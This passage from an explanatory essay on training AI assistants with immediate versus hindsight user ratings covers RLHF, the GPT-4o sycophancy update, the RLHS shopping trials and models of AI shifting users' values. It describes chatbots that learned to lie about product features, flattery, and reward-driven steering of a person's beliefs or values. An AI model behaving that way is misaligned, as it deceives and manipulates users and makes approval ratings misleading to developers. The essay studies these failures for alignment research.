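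The control group should also take a short break, as in the Facebook and ChatGPT trials, but that alone won't prevent unequal drop-out. The two groups' completion rates differed by about 2 percentage points in the 2020 election experiments and by nearly 12 in the ChatGPT trial. Paying everyone the same substantial sum for the last survey, separately from any payment for abstaining, might narrow the gap. The trial would also need more people. Detecting a difference of 0.10 in a simple comparison takes about 3,100 people, though adjusting for their starting scores would reduce this number.

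Researchers should ask participants the price question and whether they approve of what the assistant has done to their beliefs, choices and habits. They should ask both questions before the break, on its last day, and a month after participants get their assistants back. A break shows people some of what an assistant does to their lives but not how it does it, so half of the participants could also read their old conversations before the last survey.

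Suppose that 30% of the two-week group disapprove of the assistant's effect on their friendships before the break and 60% on its last day, while the control group stays at 30%. If 55% of the two-week group still disapprove after a month back with the assistant, and they are mostly the same people, then those who changed their minds disapprove both with and without it. Their earlier approval probably depended on not knowing what being without the assistant was like. If the figure instead drops back to 30%, some people will have approved when they had the assistant and disapproved when they didn't. Since they would have known both conditions, the researchers couldn't use Mill's test to choose between the two verdicts.

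## Training AI on judgements made with hindsight

Breaks and follow-up surveys show how users judge an existing assistant, but a developer could also collect later judgements during training and adjust the assistant to earn better ones. This should correct some of the faults of in-the-moment ratings, though it could reward any influence that makes users more likely to approve afterwards.

### How approval changes a model

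Developers first train a language model to predict text and then to imitate examples of good answers. They usually introduce user approval at the next stage, reinforcement learning. As OpenAI describes its process, the model writes responses to a prompt, and each response gets a score based on several reward signals. The company then updates the model to make high-scoring responses more likely.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use people's choices between pairs of responses to train a preference model, like the one Sharma and colleagues tested. Usually, the gap between two responses' scores gives the probability that a person would prefer the higher-scoring one, which is 50% for no gap and 73% for a gap of one point. The model can then score responses that nobody has read. If people tend to choose answers that praise their plans, it may score praise highly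 in new conversations too, although Sharma and colleagues' model did not clearly favour disempowering answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) instead trains the assistant on the pairs themselves, without a separate preference model.

The weight of each training signal matters as much as what it measures. Suppose a signal for accuracy and balance scores an honest answer at 0.8 and a flattering one at 0.6, while a signal based on thumbs-up data scores them at 0.5 and 0.9. If the thumbs-up signal has 10% of the weight, the honest answer scores higher overall, 0.77 to 0.63. At 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68, and training makes flattery more common.

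### The update of April 2025

Something like this seems to have happened to GPT-4o. OpenAI released an update on 24 and 25 April 2025 that made the model flatter users, encourage their anger and urge them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, the company had recognised the problem. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

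OpenAI thinks several changes, including the new signal from thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, combined to cause the problem by weakening the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI did not publish an experiment that isolated the effect of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, so the episode doesn't show how much of the flattery came from that data.

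The OpenAI case does show how approval can mislead a developer twice, first in training and then in testing. Before the release, OpenAI gave the new model to a small group of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead because users had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision. The user trial relied on thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, so it was poorly suited to revealing that training had given too much weight to approval.

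In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the problem, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would now give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. OpenAI also treats whether people return daily, weekly or monthly as a sign that ChatGPT is useful, according to *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025). Return visits are later evidence than a thumbs-up, but they can't show whether people find the assistant useful or have come to want it more while enjoying it less, as some participants did in Kirk and colleagues' trial.

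Commercial pressure may also favour quick ratings. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* that companies have reasons to reward smooth conversations that keep users engaged, but rarely measure longer-term outcomes and would find it hard to turn them into a frequent training signal.

### Rating a response after seeing what it leads to

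Waiting weeks for every rating would be slow, and letting people suffer from bad advice in order to collect their ratings would be wrong. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, propose simulating the consequences instead. Their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, has four steps:

1. A real or simulated user talks to the assistant and acts on its advice, for example by buying a television.
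2. A model simulates what happens next, such as the buyer finding out whether the television has the resolution she needed.
3. An evaluator, who may be a person or another AI, judges the conversation in the light of that outcome.
4. The researchers train the assistant on these judgements, using either a preference model or DPO.

The second step matters because someone who rates advice immediately has to predict where it will lead, and the advice may have distorted that prediction. Liang and colleagues define the user's benefit as how well her actions and the state of the world satisfy her preferences, summed over the period after the conversation, with later moments counting less. An immediate rating estimates this sum from what she believes after the conversation, while a hindsight rating estimates it from what the simulation predicts.

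Suppose a customer needs an 8K television and the shop has none. A suitable purchase would be worth 1 to her, an unsuitable one −1 and no purchase 0. If the assistant falsely claims that a set is 8K and she is 90% sure it is right, she expects a benefit of 0.8 (0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 1). If the assistant is honest, she buys nothing and her benefit is 0. She would therefore rate the dishonest assistant higher if asked immediately. Once she has bought the set and learned that it isn't 8K, her benefit is −1, so she would rate the honest assistant higher.

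The simulation doesn't have to be perfect to remove this incentive. If the simulating model isn't given what the assistant told the customer, the assistant can't improve the predicted outcome of a purchase by describing the product more favourably. But the simulation can still leave out consequences that matter. If a model predicted only whether Ruth's letters would satisfy clients, an evaluator would never learn from it that her phone calls had lapsed.

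### Satisfaction and benefit in the shopping trials

Liang and colleagues tested the method on small chatbots that advised simulated customers about products, restaurants and courses. In each shopping conversation, the chatbot could see the prices and features of three products, while the customer had to ask about them. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, served as the evaluator and simulated the outcomes. The researchers collected 11,000 comparisons for each kind of advice.

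They scored actual benefit much as in the television example, except that a suitable purchase scored less than 1 if the customer overpaid. Someone who spent £500 when a suitable product cost £400 would score 0.8. As training on immediate ratings continued, customers' satisfaction with one shopping chatbot rose while their benefit fell below zero, because the chatbot had learned to claim that products had features they lacked. When training used hindsight ratings instead, satisfaction and benefit both rose. The results for the restaurant and course chatbots were similar.

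Training on shopping tasks also affected how the models answered other questions. On tests for made-up information, where higher scores are better, the original model averaged 0.44, the one trained on immediate ratings 0.43 and the one trained with hindsight 0.50. Sycophancy scores, where lower is better, changed less, from 0.685 for the original model to 0.700 after training on immediate ratings and 0.667 after training with hindsight. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) tested the models Liang and colleagues trained on immediate ratings, and reports further evidence that this training made them indifferent to the truth.

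The researchers then recruited 200 people and randomly assigned each to one of the two kinds of shopping chatbot. Each participant received a requirement, such as 8K resolution, questioned the chatbot and decided whether to buy. Participants rated the service, and buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

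| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings were almost identical, so a company that compared the chatbots by customer satisfaction would have had no reason to choose the honest one. People's immediate ratings correlated with their actual benefit for the chatbot trained with hindsight, but the researchers found no significant correlation for the other. This suggests that training on a rating can make it less informative, although they did not test whether the two correlations differed.

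The study provides narrower evidence about retrospective judgement than its results suggest. The researchers supplied the requirement and told buyers whether the product met it, so a second rating mostly needed to reflect a fact the buyers had just read. They didn't have to remember an earlier state of mind, guess what would otherwise have happened, or decide what was worth wanting. Buyers revised their ratings sensibly under these conditions, which is encouraging for shopping advice but is weak evidence of how well people would judge six weeks of conversations with an assistant about a brother.

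### Hindsight from real use

Gebreegziabher and colleagues use a browser extension to collect ratings after real events instead of simulated ones. They do not train a model on these ratings, but their interviews show what a delayed training signal might contain. Some participants changed their minds after trying the advice, and others after checking it against another source. Hindsight doesn't always lower ratings, since one participant raised his ratings of an answer about a school project after reading several papers.

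The interviews also show that a follow-up question can affect the judgement it measures. One participant said the repeated surveys had made her more aware of the AI's habit of affirming her, and that she now took its praise less seriously. This may have improved her judgement, but a developer couldn't assume that users who had never answered such surveys would judge the same way.

The extension identifies a related email by its topic and the words it shares with the earlier conversation, so it would miss many of the most important consequences. For example, if Ruth's brother read her message and never replied, there would be no email to prompt her.

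### Preferring an answer now, or for self-discovery

A developer could also keep the timing of the rating and change the question. In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026) studied "oracular" answers, which settle a personal question for the user. Asked "Should I do a PhD?", an oracular AI would advise for or against it. A less oracular one might describe what a PhD involves or help the user think about what she wants.

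The researchers used DPO to train four open models to answer personal questions in the less oracular style. They then asked 198 people to choose between the original and retrained models' responses. People asked for their immediate preference chose the less oracular response 46% of the time, significantly less than half. Those asked which response would help them "develop their own interpretation" chose the less oracular one 53.1% of the time.

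The 7.5 percentage point difference between the two groups was statistically significant (confidence interval 2.1 to 12.9). The question moved people's choices from a small majority against the less oracular style to roughly an even split. The study doesn't establish that most people prefer that style when they consider self-discovery, because 53.1% was not significantly different from 50%.

Even a clear majority would have been hard to interpret. The second question nearly described what the researchers had trained the models to do, so someone could have picked the less oracular response because it fit the question, even if she didn't want it for herself. The people choosing also hadn't lived with the consequences of either response. The result concerns what people prefer when told to consider one goal, but to endorse a response on reflection, they would also have to decide how much that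 goal matters.

A separate part of the research came closer to testing this. Fifty-two people uploaded their ChatGPT or Claude histories and saw how often they had asked the AI to tell them what to think or do. Afterwards, 23 said they used AI more than they would ideally like, 25 said about the right amount and 4 said less. Asked how an AI should answer personal questions, 24 wanted an equal balance between giving direction and helping them think for themselves, 22 leaned towards help with thinking and 6 towards direction. These people had seen a record of their own habits, but the report contrasted "Tell me what to think or do" with "Help me work it out myself", and few people would be proud to be mostly in the first category.

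An ordinary reward signal might also undo this kind of training. When Cheng and colleagues used an existing preference model to grade the answers, the models that had become least oracular tended to get the lowest quality scores. Their clarifying questions seemed less helpful at the time, and the scores could not reflect any later benefit.

### When the values behind the rating have changed

In Liang and colleagues' formula, θ stays the same. The customer wants 8K before the conversation, during it and when she opens the box, so showing her the outcome corrects her rating. Hindsight would not work in the same way for Frances, because although she knows many of the consequences of her conversations by April, she judges them with values that the conversations helped to produce.

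*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models a person's values as something an AI's actions can change. A standard model of decision-making uses a fixed reward function to score the results of an AI's actions. In this paper's model, each action can change both the world and θ, which covers anything that affects how the person evaluates an action, including her beliefs and emotions. The same person can then score the same action differently at different times, so the developer has to decide which scores count.

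The paper gives the example of Bob, whom an AI could turn into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy content. Bob scores being shown this content at −100 before he is converted and +100 afterwards. If each step is scored by Bob's values at the time, the AI loses 100 the first time it shows him the content and gains 100 each time after that. Showing him the content is therefore the best plan whenever there are more than two steps.

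This example follows Frances over two weeks, again with invented figures. She starts with board-first values, and if the assistant steers her towards home in either week, she adopts home-first values and keeps them. Each row assumes that the assistant does the same thing in both weeks and that each week contributes half the total.

| What the assistant does | Total by board-first values | Total by home-first values | Values she ends with |
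|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | Board-first |
| Helps her campaign for the seat | 12 | −20 | Board-first |
| Shortens her paperwork | 6 | 6 | Board-first |
| Steers her towards home | −16 | 20 | Home-first |

An assistant trained to satisfy Frances's initial values should help with the campaign, which scores 12. If it is trained to satisfy the values she ends with, the four plans score 0, 12, 6 and 20, and it should steer her. Steering scores highest because it changes Frances into someone who gives higher scores. A developer could instead require a plan to be at least as good as doing nothing by both sets of values. Only doing nothing and shortening her paperwork meet this requirement, and shortening her paperwork is better than doing nothing by both sets. Combining different actions across the two weeks would not change any of these recommendations.

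A fourth rule scores each week by the values she holds when it begins. Steering then scores -8 in the first week and 10 in every later one, while campaigning scores 6 a week. Over two weeks campaigning scores higher, 12 to 2, but over five weeks steering does, 32 to 30. In this case, a developer who extended the training period to capture long-term satisfaction would make steering the higher-scoring choice. Shortening the period isn't a reliable fix, because some harmful influences raise the score immediately. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which gets an immediate click but reduces trust later.

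Training an AI on users' initial values can also cause problems. A therapy chatbot trained to please a client as he was on the first day might reinforce his unhealthy thinking. Such training can even reward an AI for changing the person. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life once he became one. An AI that served his ambition would push him to become a poet and remain one.

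### Permitting influence and forbidding too much

Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives and found that each could either encourage undesirable influence or make the AI too cautious to be useful. They describe scoring an AI by the person's final values as giving it "carte blanche" to influence people, since the person's earlier objections are ignored. They also argue that ordinary RLHF resembles this objective. People rate an answer after reading it, so a model can get higher ratings by using flattery or an air of authority to persuade them that the answer was good. Even an immediate thumbs-up comes after some influence, and collecting the rating two weeks later allows more.

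Their most cautious proposal allows an AI to influence a person only if its plan is at least as good as inaction by the values of each of the person's possible selves. This often rules out everything except doing nothing. If the assistant had no way to shorten Frances's paperwork, it could neither help her campaign nor talk to her about home in a way that changed her mind. In Bob's case too, doing nothing is the only plan that meets the requirement.

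Protecting Bob seems right, but the same numbers could describe a man who dreads exercise and would love it within a month. Carroll and colleagues note that, for their examples generally, a different story can make the influence look desirable without changing the mathematics. A developer therefore can't tell from the scores which changes to permit. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) similarly argues that when people's moral preferences vary over time, an AI should follow some changes and ignore others, depending on what caused them.

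*Constructive Alignment* objects that the cautious rule would probably recommend inaction in most real situations. It proposes letting the AI pursue a person's well-being within limits, including how far it may shift her preferences and how dissatisfied she may end up with the result. This would let an assistant help Frances reconsider her priorities without pushing her into an entirely new life. Someone would still have to set the limits, and a limit on the size of a change would restrict helping a person leave a cult about as much as persuading her to join one.

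With simulated hindsight, unlike real hindsight, a developer could show Frances the April consequences while she still had her January values, so she could reject the steering before it changed her. The main disadvantage of relying on her initial values is that she might reject a change she would have been right to welcome, particularly since projection bias would make it hard for her to imagine how much she would later enjoy evenings at home. The endorsement standard in Claude's constitution leaves open whether to rely on her January values or her April ones.

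### What a model could learn from later ratings

There is a strong case for using later ratings for many ordinary requests. Someone who asks for a recipe, a product or a piece of code usually wants the same thing a week later, and by then knows whether she got it. The estate agent who passed on a repealed policy would have rated the assistant's answer well at first and badly later. Changed values can affect immediate ratings too, because an assistant can flatter or frighten someone within a single conversation.

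The argument against training on later judgements is that training changes what they are evidence of. In the example at the start, 80 of the 100 users called the assistant's influence good: 66 of the 70 who would endorse it on reflection and 14 of the 30 who would not. Suppose a developer trains the assistant to raise that total, and it learns to make people feel that the changes in their lives were their own idea. If 27 of the 30 now call the influence good, the total rises to 93. The developer sees a 13-point improvement, although no more users would endorse the influence than before, and a favourable judgement is now weaker evidence that a user would endorse it.

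This process doesn't require the model to plan. Training makes whatever behaviour earned the higher rating more likely, and a higher later rating can come from good advice, a cheerful week or a change in the user's standards, all of which produce the same reward. At the extreme, training would favour the kind of influence that the reluctant adoptive father was glad of afterwards.

One partial safeguard would be to let users' later disapproval lower a response's score without letting their later approval raise it. Regret is often stronger evidence that an influence was bad than silence is that it was good, and the assistant could not raise its score by making users grateful. It could still avoid a lower score by making them less likely to feel regret, so the developer would also need judgements kept out of training, from users who had seen their earlier goals and spent some time away from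 the assistant.
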